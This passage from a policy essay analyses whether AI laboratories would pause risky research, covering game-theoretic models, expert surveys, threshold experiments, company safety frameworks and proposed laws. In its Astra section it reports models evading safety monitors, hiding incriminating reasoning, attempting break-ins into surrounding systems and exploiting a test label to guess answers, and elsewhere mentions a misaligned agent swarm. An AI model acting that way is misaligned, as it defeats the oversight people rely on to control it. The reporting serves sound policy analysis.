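In both rows, the sceptical laboratory does better by continuing. The worried laboratory can work this out, so it continues too, since that gives it −15 instead of −23. An observer who saw both laboratories racing might conclude that neither took the danger seriously.

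The same thing can happen when both laboratories agree about the danger but disagree about waiting. In the earlier worked example, q was the chance that the evidence and an effective remedy would arrive in time. A laboratory that expects to stop later if the evidence requires it will put the danger of continuing for now at roughly p(1 − q). With p at 0.2 and q at 0.9, that is 0.02, so the laboratory behaves just like the sceptic. Telling it how terrible a disaster would be may achieve little, because it already accepts that and instead needs evidence that a late halt would probably fail.

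### What would change each laboratory's choice

The sceptic will want a joint suspension only if persuasion raises its estimate from 2% to above 5%, and will keep to one voluntarily only if the estimate rises above 8%. The worried laboratory could instead pay the sceptic to stop. The sceptic would get 6 by continuing alone, so it needs more than 6, and the worried laboratory could pay up to 15 and still be better off than if both continued. But such payments would reward laboratories for claiming to be sceptical. They might also be illegal, since Kommersant's *Politico* points out that even a simple agreement among the leading laboratories to slow down could look like collusion under US antitrust law.

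A laboratory with p at 0.06 already prefers that both suspend, but it would gain 2 by breaking the agreement, so a penalty of more than 2 would keep it in. A penalty of more than 8 would make even a laboratory that saw no danger suspend. A government could therefore impose a suspension without the sceptical laboratory's consent, but someone would have to persuade the government to do so, and the same disagreement about waiting would arise there.

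For a laboratory that puts the danger above 8%, the main problem is trust. If p is its estimate of the danger and r is the probability that the other laboratory will suspend, suspending is better when r is greater than 0.08/p. A laboratory that puts the danger at 20% needs to be more than 40% confident that its rival will suspend, while one that puts it at 10% needs to be more than 80% confident. Inspections could provide that confidence, but they would not help with a sceptic that puts the danger below 8%, since they would only confirm that it was continuing its research.

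### How far expert estimates diverge

Researchers' estimates range from well below these lines to well above them. AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed people who had published at leading AI conferences and in a major journal, and released the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), 51% of respondents put the probability that AI will cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, at 10% or more, and about a quarter put it at 25% or more. The answers date from December 2024, only about a tenth of those invited replied, and the sample probably underrepresents researchers at frontier companies.

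The game's 8% threshold depends on invented payoffs, and survey respondents estimated the total danger from AI rather than the part a suspension would remove. But the spread of their answers shows why moderately worried laboratories might not stop. Suppose a laboratory knows nothing about its rival's views and treats it as a researcher drawn at random from the survey. The rival then has about an even chance of being worried enough to suspend, so the laboratory should suspend only if its own estimate is above about 16%. If the rival reasons in the same way, it will also need a higher estimate and be less likely to suspend. If only the quarter of researchers with the highest estimates would suspend, a laboratory would need an estimate of about 31% to join them.

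Part of the disagreement is about speed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey from May and June on the probability that, by 2100, AI will directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median expert's estimate was 2% if AI progresses slowly up to 2030 and 10% if it progresses rapidly. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves less time to adapt. But they disagreed about q, since some expected smaller disasters to bring in protective rules before one on that scale could happen.

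Opinion is also divided on recursive self-improvement, the research a suspension would most likely target. In an October poll of 103 AI researchers by the news site Cybernews, 30.4% thought it very plausible that self-improving AI would be a major risk to humanity within five years, 33.3% somewhat plausible, and 7.8% not at all plausible. Almost 40% wanted the most advanced systems developed more slowly, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half favoured slowing or stopping, in what may be the same poll.

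Even people who are equally worried may want to suspend different things. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to choose the three risks, out of 24, that concerned them most over the next five years. Only 26.8% chose the top risk, weapons and cyberattacks. If the experts had picked at random, 12.5% would have chosen each risk.

AI models' estimates of existential risk from AI vary much less. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports a median estimate of 10% across 241 models, with 90% of the estimates between 3.5% and 15.8%. But the models are not much use for settling the disagreement impartially, because they probably learned from many of the same texts.

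### Experiments with an uncertain threshold

People can also fail to cooperate when they agree on all the probabilities but do not know how much restraint is enough. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested this with 400 students in Germany, in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten at €1 each, and every chip bought paid each group member €0.05. If the group bought too few chips, each member lost €15. Before buying, the students proposed a group target and pledged their own contributions, but neither was binding.

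When the students knew that their group needed 150 chips, 8 of 10 groups avoided the loss. In each of the two groups that failed, one person had bought far fewer chips than they pledged. When the students knew the threshold but the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, all 10 groups avoided it. When the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200 chips, the loss was certain for 16 of 20 groups and at least 80% likely for the other four. These 20 groups proposed higher targets than the others but bought only about half as many chips.

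A follow-up, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014), varied the width of the range. Its results for the known threshold and the widest range exactly match those of the earlier experiment, so the groups in those two conditions are probably the same ones.

| Where the threshold could lie | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Students who bought at least as many chips as they pledged |
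|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | None | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | None | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | None | 18% |

The value of one more chip explains the sudden change. Once a group's total is inside the range from 145 to 155, an extra chip cuts the chance of losing €15 by a tenth, which is worth €1.50 to the buyer. Every chip also pays €0.05, so the buyer gains €1.55 for the €1 it costs. If the range is 140 to 160, an extra chip is worth only €0.80 to the buyer, including the €0.05, though it is worth €8 to the group. The incentive to contribute disappears once the range is wider than about 16 chips. Barrett writes in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that when everyone knows the threshold, "nature herself enforces an agreement", because anyone who holds back brings on the disaster.

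Nobody knows how capable an AI system must be to become uncontrollable, so AI laboratories are probably nearer to the bottom of the table than the top. A company can reason that its next model will almost certainly not become uncontrollable, and it may be right about every model until one does.

These results give supporters of waiting some encouragement. If more research located the danger precisely, laboratories that now distrust one another might be able to agree to suspend research. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) tested a similar idea in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*. Their 240 participants played in groups of six over ten rounds. A quarter of the groups knew from the start that they needed to contribute $120 in total, while the rest knew only that the figure was between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some of the rest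 learned that it was between $84 and $156, and others that it was between $108 and $132.

At a threshold of $120, the middle of every range, 30% of groups without a warning would have avoided the loss. This rose to 40% with the vaguer warning and 70% with the more precise one, compared with 90% when groups knew the threshold from the start. The precise warning clearly increased contributions, but with only ten groups in each condition, the higher success rate could be due to chance. Only 20% of groups given the precise warning contributed the $132 that would have made them safe. A warning therefore has to be very precise to help much, and the tests that AI companies run today are probably far less precise than that.

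All of these players faced the same payoffs and knew the same odds, so the experiments are evidence about shared uncertainty. Real laboratories that also disagree about the odds would presumably find it harder to cooperate. But the heads of a few AI companies can talk for months, while the students had only one or two chances to exchange numbers. Hurlstone and colleagues also cite research in which people cooperated more with an uncertain threshold than with no threshold, so vague warnings may be better than none.

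### Whether competition is the real obstacle

Disagreement about danger may matter less than it seems if companies race even when they accept that the research is dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a race in which every team agrees about the risk. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the winner is the team whose capability minus its safety level is highest. The chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety level.

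The teams also have a level of enmity, e, which is 0 if a team does not mind who wins and 1 if a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. If n teams know nothing about anyone's capability, each chooses a safety level of μ/(en), up to the maximum of 1. The table applies the formulas with μ set to 1.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
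|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% chance of disaster | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Rivalry alone can therefore produce a very dangerous race. Less enmity always makes the race safer, and having fewer teams usually does. Information about capabilities makes the race more dangerous, because a team that knows it is behind, or that a rival is close, has more reason to cut corners on safety. This is a problem for process rules that make companies publish what their models can do, but not for reports on whether a rival has stopped, which the worried laboratories in the two-laboratory game need. The race model does not let teams agree to stop, so it cannot show whether such an agreement would hold.

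The two-laboratory game can separate the effects of disagreement and competition. A laboratory that puts p at 0.02 would continue even if it had no rival, because it gains 5 and expects to lose only 2. Disagreement can therefore prevent a joint suspension without competition, but resolving it does not guarantee one. If both laboratories put p at 0.2, joint suspension becomes possible, but both may still continue if neither trusts the other.

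Some evidence suggests that competition keeps people who accept the danger from suspending research. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Amodei's estimate of a 10% to 25% chance that AI goes catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation. It also quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk calling AI a threat to humanity's existence or civilisation. All three run companies that build frontier models. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that executives and senior researchers play down their fears in the press but admit them in private, according to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). If these people mean what they say, they are above the 8% line in the game but lack confidence that others would stop too.

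But statements like these take little effort, and they can make a company's products sound powerful. Musk's actions fit his words poorly, since he reportedly helped persuade Trump in May to cancel even a voluntary testing scheme. A person can also think AI very dangerous while believing that their own work makes it safer. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reported that Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind, called his own estimate of at least a 10% chance of human extinction "ridiculously high". But he has said he would leave if he did not believe his work directly reduced the risk. Someone in his position disagrees with supporters of a suspension about what stopping would achieve, rather than doubting AI's dangers or wanting to win.

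Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind and puts the chance of extinction at about half, thinks the companies exaggerate the problem of coordination. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that he told Reuters they could simply stop on their own. Whether he is right depends on the game's assumption that the danger is just as great if only one laboratory continues. If the danger instead halves, a laboratory that suspends avoids an expected loss of 50p and gives up 8, whatever its rival does, so it should stop alone if p is above 0.16. A company that estimates p at 20% could then no longer cite its rival as a reason to continue.

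If only one of two laboratories stopped, the danger would probably fall by less than half with the other close behind, and by more with the other far behind. A company that says stopping alone is pointless is therefore making a factual claim about its lead, and outsiders could ask it for evidence. Competition with China raises the same question about a country's lead.

OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some work unilaterally in 2026, which neither laboratory in the original game would do. Those pauses were short, followed failures in the companies' own systems, and probably hurt the companies far less than abandoning a line of research would have. They suggest that companies can make brief, limited halts despite competition, but provide little evidence about whether a company would give up its competitive position.

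### The unilateralist's curse

Research that should stop may continue even if every laboratory wants only what is best for the world. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) explain why in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. When any member of a group can take a step alone, the member who most overestimates the step's value decides for everyone. For example, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia in 1859. Thomas Austin, a landowner who thought a few could do little harm, imported them, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

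In a model by Bostrom and colleagues, each member's estimate is the true value plus a random error, and each member acts if their estimate is above zero. If the true value is −1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, one person acts wrongly about 16% of the time. Even if no one is biased or selfish, the chance that at least one person acts is about 50% with four people and 58% with five.

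The curse also works in reverse when a plan, such as a joint suspension, needs every member to take part. If the suspension's true value is +1 and five laboratories judge it independently, there is a 58% chance that at least one will wrongly refuse. As the number of capable laboratories grows, a voluntary suspension becomes less likely, even if their average judgement is as good as before.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that members of a group share their evidence, though people often still disagree afterwards. An optimist can also consider that if no one else is in favour of going ahead, the most likely explanation may be that the optimist is mistaken. In one version of the paper's model, each of four people should act only if their estimate of the value is at least one standard deviation above zero. Members can also defer to a law or a majority vote, whatever they privately believe. The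 paper gives the recombinant DNA moratorium as an example of researchers holding back until the group could decide.

A vote among AI laboratories would leave out people who chose not to build frontier models because they thought it was too dangerous, and everyone else the result would affect. Opinion outside the industry may be quite different. Kommersant reports that in a September 2026 poll for Politico, 48% of Americans wanted to pause the development of advanced AI and 31% wanted to continue.

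### Disagreement as protection against mistaken suspensions

A suspension can also be a mistake. If every laboratory had to share one view of the danger, a single error could stop useful research everywhere, and nobody would be doing the work that could show the fear was unfounded. Bostrom and colleagues admit that mavericks who ignored their contemporaries have often brought progress. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War when most people with access to them would probably have voted against leaking them. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* builds on the admission about mavericks and argues that independent action has generally done more good than harm.

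Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember successful mavericks better than failed ones. They add that past societies were often too deferential, so some excess independence may have been a useful correction. That correction is less needed in AI, where researchers and investors already reward people for moving first.

In their model, if five laboratories must all agree to a suspension whose true value is −1, it goes ahead only about once in 10,000 cases, compared with 3% of the time under majority voting. But when the suspension's true value is +1, requiring unanimity blocks it 58% of the time, while majority voting blocks it only 3% of the time. If good and bad suspensions are equally common, unanimity is the better rule only when a needless suspension does at least 18 times as much harm as failing to make a necessary one.

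Someone who expects enormous benefits from AI and doubts that it could cause a catastrophe might accept a rule that lets one sceptic block a suspension. The rule is hard to accept for a short suspension that ends unless the laboratories renew it, since they can correct a needless halt with fairly little loss. The case for the rule is much better when the halt would be permanent.

Majority voting looks this accurate only because the model assumes that the laboratories' errors are independent. AI laboratories hire from one another, read the same papers and run similar tests, so most of them could easily be wrong together, in either direction. A sceptical laboratory therefore helps the others by explaining its reasons and publishing its evidence, even if they outvote it. It can do that without continuing the research, unless the only way to prove its point is to build the system the others fear.

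## Rules and pledges that take effect when a threshold is crossed

Laboratories that disagree about how dangerous AI is today may still agree on what they would do if a model passed a particular test. A trigger commitment puts that agreement in writing before the result comes in. Sceptics who expect the threshold to be far off can sign it alongside more worried people who expect it to apply soon.

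### The parts of an if-then commitment

Karnofsky (2024), in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, argued in detail for these commitments, which he had helped develop the year before. A developer commits that if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and that it will delay the model if they are not ready. Karnofsky discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

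His main example is a model that could advise someone on making a chemical or biological weapon. The threshold is crossed when the model's advice would give a person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise, a substantial chance (such as more than 10%) of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. Once a model has this capability, the developer may deploy it only if determined users would reliably fail to get this advice. The developer must also store the weights where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them. A developer that cannot do both should not deploy the model or even keep it.

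Testing for the capability is harder than describing it. Testers cannot ask novices to build a real weapon, and trials with harmless substitutes are slow and expensive. Developers therefore mostly test models on questions that are easier than the real task. A model that fails them is probably not dangerous, but a model that passes may still be unable to do the real task. Karnofsky proposes leaving a buffer by applying the safeguards once tests suggest that the capability is near.

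Someone also has to judge whether the tests were good enough and whether the safeguards work. In 2024 the companies did this themselves, with some involvement from their boards and plans for outside audits. Karnofsky did not expect voluntary promises to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities. He wanted independent auditors and eventually regulation. He thought that in about two years companies might have practices mature enough for regulators to copy.

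A trigger already in law makes it more likely that a safeguard arrives in time, because it can apply as soon as someone finds that the threshold has been crossed. It does not shorten the time engineers need to build the safeguard. Karnofsky also accepts that the method works better for a few large disasters than for harms that build up through many small incidents.

### Anthropic's 2023 policy and the Seoul commitments

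Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy defined AI Safety Levels, modelled loosely on laboratory biosafety levels, with stricter safeguards for more capable models. Level 3 covered models that could substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, and Anthropic left level 4 and above largely undefined. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

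In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish similar frameworks before the next summit, in France in 2025. Each framework would set thresholds at which a severe risk became intolerable. In the text that Karnofsky quotes, the companies committed, in the extreme, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below those thresholds. The promise covers research as well as sales. But each company would choose its own thresholds, with input from governments "as appropriate", and assess for itself whether a model had breached them.

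The early pledges changed what companies built. In May 2025, Anthropic applied its level 3 safeguards, which include classifiers that block dangerous requests and answers about weapons. It says that some other companies adopted similar classifiers. According to GovAI, frameworks of this kind also served as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU. Those laws made parts of the voluntary practice compulsory, mainly the publication of a framework.

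### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer contained the commitment to pause. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, which weakened the case for asking other companies and governments to act. Governments had moved slowly and had come to put competitiveness first. And a company acting alone might be unable to achieve the safeguards for the highest levels. Anthropic cited a RAND report which said that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

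The company also argued that pausing alone could make the world less safe. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) quotes it as saying that if one developer stopped while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Semafor reported that an executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

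The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It replaces some firm commitments with public goals, and the company grades its own progress toward them. It also requires Anthropic to publish a risk report every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances. Outsiders can check these reports, as METR did with one of them in its November 2026 review.

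Critics can fairly object to the timing. By its own account, Anthropic had met the level 3 requirements alone and at reasonable cost. It dropped the pledge before reaching the levels where keeping it might have become very expensive and where a promise to pause would have mattered most. Anthropic had also hoped that its thresholds would persuade governments and competitors to act, and withdrawing its own promise makes it less persuasive.

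Anthropic replies that it could have kept the promise in name only by defining the safeguards for levels 4 and 5 so that they were easy to meet. It preferred to revise the policy openly. Revising it openly is better than keeping an empty pledge, but it still leaves the decision to pause with whoever runs the company at the time.

### Astra and OpenAI's Critical threshold

OpenAI kept a stronger written promise and had to apply it in 2026. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

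OpenAI said that if it had a Critical model, it would "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The safeguards would also have to reduce the risk sufficiently during development, even if the company planned no release. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them.

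The table shows how OpenAI applied this to GPT-6 Astra.

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's finding | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | It could not rule out that Astra was Critical | Paused Astra work that did not meet new security controls |
| 18 August | Preliminary evidence that Astra might be Critical | Disclosed a two-week pause in some training; kept its largest planned run on hold; continued smaller ones |
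| 28 August | No new finding announced | Restarted the large run under new requirements |
| 1 September | Astra was Critical | Judged its safeguards sufficient for release |
| 3 September | The same, in the model's system card | Began the release, with advanced cyber abilities limited to a group of testers |

The evidence for the rating was strong. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model built an attack that took control of a computer when its browser opened a file. The model also combined several flaws in a well-protected operating system to gain full control of it.

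OpenAI slowed down without ever halting all work on Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) said that the framework required the slowdown, but the framework's word for a Critical model is "halt". The company could answer that it did not find Astra to be Critical until 1 September, and had stricter controls in place by then. That is a reasonable reading of the text but a weak defence on safety, because Astra probably had most of the relevant abilities while OpenAI was still assessing them. The announcements of 7 August, 18 August and 1 September describe many new controls without identifying them as the promised Critical standard, so it is hard to tell from them whether OpenAI had met its condition for continuing or had just decided that its precautions were good enough.

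The case for releasing the model was also mixed. Astra refused 91.5% of requests meant to get around its cyber safeguards, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. In a test modelled on the Hugging Face attack, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into surrounding systems 56% of the time and Astra never did. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning. Astra could also sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors, which were one of the main safeguards, when testers told it to. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning that observing no failures did not establish that the model was reliable in all settings.

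The threshold was fairly effective at prompting disclosure and precautions. OpenAI publicly disclosed its suspicion within a day of forming it, restricted internal work, and accepted monitoring that used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. The threshold was less effective at delaying the release, which began 27 days after the first warning. Even that delay is hard to attribute to the threshold alone, because the July break-in had already led OpenAI to pause some work.

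### Tests that cannot rule a danger out

Both companies found that their tests could not always show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so the company can no longer argue confidently that the risk is low. But passing does not show that the risk is high, and laboratory trials are too slow to settle the question.

General improvement in AI can make a test for a dangerous capability uninformative, even if nobody changes the test, because it becomes easy enough for more harmless models to pass. Suppose that 10% of new models have the capability and that all of these pass. If half of the harmless models also pass, a pass raises the probability that a model has the capability from 10% to 18%. If 90% of the harmless models pass, the probability rises only to 11%.

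OpenAI's biology results have the same problem. Astra exceeded the company's marks for High capability on three of four tests, but OpenAI thinks two of those three may have become too easy. Astra scored 63% on one of them, below the mark of 80%, but its score rose to 90% when OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers to avoid underestimating the model. The company set preliminary marks for three new tests of Critical capability, partly from a survey of 14 outside experts. It also retired a test because some versions of the model had worked out from a label in the software that only one of the five options was right.

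Karnofsky's answer is the buffer, which means treating a danger as present when nobody can rule it out. Anthropic did this when it applied its level 3 safeguards, and OpenAI did it in part on 7 August. The buffer is a good answer when the safeguard is a classifier or tighter security, because a false alarm then does fairly little harm, but it is harder to accept when the safeguard is a halt to research. It also works only for companies already willing to be cautious. Anthropic found that an ambiguous result was enough to change its own behaviour but was a weak argument for asking others to change theirs.

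OpenAI has since moved towards asking for evidence of safety at every stage. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) requires a model to pass one safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before release. This makes any single threshold less important. But a test that cannot rule out danger cannot prove safety either, so someone who works for OpenAI or sits on its board still has to decide how much doubt to accept.

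A threshold can also be defined so that it is crossed late. Under one of OpenAI's two definitions, a model reaches Critical self-improvement when it makes the company progress five times as fast as in 2024 for several months, for example by producing a new generation of models in four weeks. Four months at that pace would produce about four generations. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator. The other definition, an AI agent better than any human research scientist, could give an earlier warning if someone could measure it reliably. A suspension of research that depended on the first definition would probably begin after much of the progress it was supposed to prevent.

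### Thresholds that companies can rewrite

A company that writes its own threshold can usually change it. OpenAI's original framework, as Karnofsky describes it, allowed further development only of models that scored High or below after safeguards. The 2025 version instead halts development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, although it separately requires that they work. It also said OpenAI expected to update the framework again before any model became Critical. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published 11 days after the first warning about Astra, still promised a revision.

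The 2025 revision also removed persuasion from the list of tracked dangers. OpenAI reasoned that it did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm, which means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Courtney Radsch, a researcher on AI ethics, called the framework "another example of the technology sector's hubris", according to Fortune (2025). *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review, described the new version as clearer and better on the risks of internal use, but said it "isn't much of a commitment" because the sections on safeguards did not state how sure OpenAI had to be that the safeguards worked.

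Defenders of company frameworks reply that companies wrote the first ones before they understood the models, and that mistaken thresholds should be changed. Karnofsky described the early commitments as experiments that might look ill-conceived within a year or two. The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more versions published between April and July 2026, but frequent revision is not in itself a sign of bad faith.

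This reply justifies revising a threshold, but not letting a company do so alone when one of its models is about to cross it. Any change that weakens a safeguard could require approval from a regulator or an independent board, or could apply only to models whose training has not yet begun. Either rule would let companies correct mistakes while removing much of the temptation to redefine what counts as dangerous once complying with the threshold becomes expensive.

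### Pledges that depend on rivals

Karnofsky suggested that early pledges could include an escape clause, under which a company may stop complying if a rival that has made no such pledge is close to building a more capable model. OpenAI's escape clause is narrower. The company may lower its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must say so publicly, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the other developer.

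One careless company can release all the others from their pledges. If five developers each have a 90% chance of keeping a pledge, and decide independently, there is a 59% chance that all five will keep it. OpenAI's conditions limit the damage, but the company judges for itself whether it has met them.

Defenders can say that a company may well break an unconditional promise to stop alone, as Anthropic's revision suggests. A conditional promise can also help build trust between rivals, because a laboratory can offer to stop only if the others do, and so avoid the risk of stopping alone. But that requires a way to verify what the others are doing, and a promise to stop if they do. A clause that only lets a company give up its safeguards under certain conditions provides neither.

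Companies also have more freedom to act alone than these clauses suggest. OpenAI slowed its work on Astra while its competitors continued. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that, a week after OpenAI's first warning about Astra, Anthropic said its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its latest report. The delay lasted only weeks, so we can infer little from it about a longer halt, but it is a reason to ask for evidence when a company claims that competition leaves it no choice.

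### Compute thresholds, review dates and expiry clauses

A legislature can set the threshold itself instead of leaving it to the company, but it then has to write a rule for technology that will change. In The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser, two scholars of technology regulation, argue that legislators should expect to get the rule partly wrong. They write that in the early days of steam trains, the authorities worried that passengers would run out of oxygen above 20 miles an hour and neglected the much greater danger of exploding boilers.

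They argue against waiting, because doing nothing also shapes how a technology develops. They compare it to letting pollution run its course before starting to clean up. In their view, the choice between a bad rule and dangerous inaction is a false one, because it assumes that legislators get only one attempt. They want regulators to collect evidence throughout the life of a rule, adjust the rule repeatedly, and improve how they learn.

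This is a good answer to Amodei's worry about rigid laws, as long as the revisions happen. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser admit that rules are hard to agree on and that institutions prefer stability to revision. A rule that is easy to revise is also easier to weaken. The European Commission announced changes to the AI Act before it was fully in force, and the two scholars mention reports that pressure from the Trump administration prompted the changes. Their argument is weakest for an irreversible disaster, since legislators may not get a second attempt.

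Several legal forms build in a later change. They differ most in what happens if legislators cannot agree on anything further.

| Form | What brings it into play | If legislators then do nothing | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | The computing power used in training | The duty applies to every model above the line | Computing power is only a rough guide to danger |
| Capability threshold | A test result | The safeguard applies | The tests may be unclear, and someone has to judge them |
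| Review date | A date | The rule stays as it is | Officials may write a review that nobody acts on |
| Expiry clause | A date | The rule ends | A necessary rule may lapse because of deadlock |

A compute threshold is useful because a company can estimate before training begins how much computing power it will use. But a fixed threshold goes out of date as training methods improve. If the computing power needed for a given capability halves each year, a model that needed 10²⁵ operations will need only 1.25 × 10²⁴ three years later, and a threshold of 10²⁵ will miss it. Compute thresholds are therefore better for deciding which models need testing than for deciding which are dangerous. A capability threshold can then determine the safeguards, much as in Amodei's proposal for compulsory testing.

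Those who favour waiting have good reason to prefer expiry clauses, because anyone who wants to keep the rule must argue for it again. Those who fear a catastrophe will usually prefer a review date, because a divided legislature could let a safeguard expire without deciding that it was unnecessary. The choice could depend on how much harm the rule would do if it lasted too long. A reporting duty would do little, so a review date is probably enough, but a needless ban could do much more, which is a reason to give it an expiry clause.

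The case for an expiry clause is strongest for a suspension of research, but a date alone is a weak basis for ending one, as the bird flu pause showed. Legislators could combine the date with a trigger. For example, a suspension might lapse after six months unless a body independent of both the companies and their critics reported that developers still could not pass a stated containment test. This would give developers a reason to work on containment during the suspension.

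## Proposals to slow AI systems that build AI

In the autumn of 2026, politicians and the heads of AI companies proposed limits on recursive self-improvement, the research that a suspension would most likely target. The proposals range from a two-week rule inside one company to a permanent ban with prison sentences of up to 20 years.

Employees had spoken first, in a July letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. It had the support of 1,134 staff at companies including OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). They know the work firsthand, and many would probably lose money if it slowed down, so the letter is good evidence that their worry is sincere but much weaker evidence of how large the danger is.

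AI systems already do part of the research on their successors, and METR thinks this is the main reason Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled. Full recursive self-improvement, with no human involvement, does not exist yet. Limiting only the full version would change little today, but limiting AI's help with research would affect companies' everyday work.

### Amodei's plan of September

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons why companies should slow the improvement of their models. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation. Second, the break-in at Hugging Face had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents could do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. People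 will be able to judge this forecast by September 2027, unlike most estimates of extinction risk.

When people proposed a pause in 2023, Amodei thought it made little sense, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the risks of stronger ones. He now thinks that an extra year or two, spent on safety research, could greatly reduce the danger. This is an option-value argument for having waited until 2026. But researchers will learn even more from next year's models, so the same argument could justify waiting again. Amodei answers that next year's models may also be able to do far more damage.

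His plan had three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would then try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first. The evaluators would have desks, badges and company computers, and would publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026). Anthropic could remove sensitive information, but not a finding just because it was unfavourable. As Infobae points out, this lets others check what the company does without slowing it down.

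### What he asked Congress for in November

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) turned the plan into an outline for a law. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes its five parts. Frontier companies would assess the risks whenever they began to train a new model or use one internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models. Embedded evaluators would become compulsory. A waiting period would limit how fast AI could improve itself. An agency would set capability thresholds that no model could pass without matching improvements in safety. The essay does not suggest values for these thresholds.

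In June, Amodei wanted the government to be able to block a model's deployment but did not ask for a power to stop training. The November outline would also let regulators block training runs and internal use. The OpenAI break-in happened at these stages, which most existing law leaves to companies.

He still rejects a pause, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable", because he believes that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that people can build AI safely.

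### How the waiting period would work

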